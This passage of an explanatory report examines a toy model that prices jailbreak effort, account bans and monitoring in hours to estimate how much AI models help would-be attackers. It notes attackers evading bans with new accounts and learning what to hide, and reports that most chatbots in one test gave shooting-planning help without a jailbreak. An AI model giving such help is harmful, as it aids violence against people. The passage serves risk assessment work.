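Clymer and colleagues convert account bans into time. In their hypothetical example, the developer tells testers during the main test when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded hours, because real bans would interrupt their search for jailbreaks. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try. If each ban added four hours, an attacker banned three times would need twelve more hours.

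The actual effort may be much lower where identity checks are weak. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the attacker opened a second account soon after OpenAI banned her first.

Monitoring can also make each later request harder, even without banning the account. OpenAI says it can place a suspicious account under closer review or restrict what the model will do for that user. With GPT-6 Astra, it can make the model refuse a broader range of biological and hacking requests from users it considers high risk. In the formula, *E*(*r*) would then rise faster as an attacker made more suspicious requests.

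Counting only lost time probably understates what bans and monitoring can do. A ban might frighten someone into giving up when they would otherwise have kept trying for another 100 hours, and a report to the police could end the plot. But a ban can also teach a user what to hide, as it did in Tumbler Ridge. The uplift model leaves out all these effects because it assumes that the AI model affects risk only through how long an attempt takes.

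### Where the estimate fails

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than having no model. For conventional violence, persistence is the weakest input. The FBI's planning times come only from people who carried out attacks, so they omit those who gave up, the people a delay is most likely to stop. They are also measured in calendar days, and a person who plans for four weeks may work on it for 100 hours or for five. Asking experts to fill the gap is risky, since experts greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in Active Site's laboratory trial.

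The method also works best when an attacker needs help many times. OpenAI expects someone developing a biological weapon to need repeated troubleshooting, and a serious hacking operation to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Each exchange gives the safeguards another chance to stop the attacker. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. Someone planning a shooting may want only a map and some advice on weapons. Most of the chatbots in CCDH's test supplied these without a jailbreak, so *E*(*r*) was zero for those requests. GAO's figure of under 12 hours can't be used for *E*(*r*) because it covers generating the plans as well as getting past refusals.

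A stripped model also reduces *E*(*r*) to zero for any number of requests. If a stripped model in the worked example gave half the benefit of the leading model, each hour of work would add 0.075 percentage points to the chance of success. The uplift would be 9.5 successes a year, compared with 8.2 for the leading model with safeguards that take twelve hours to bypass.

The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worthwhile because they delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. The delay is most valuable against attacks that require abilities only the newest models have, and it offers much less protection against a shooting or a stabbing.
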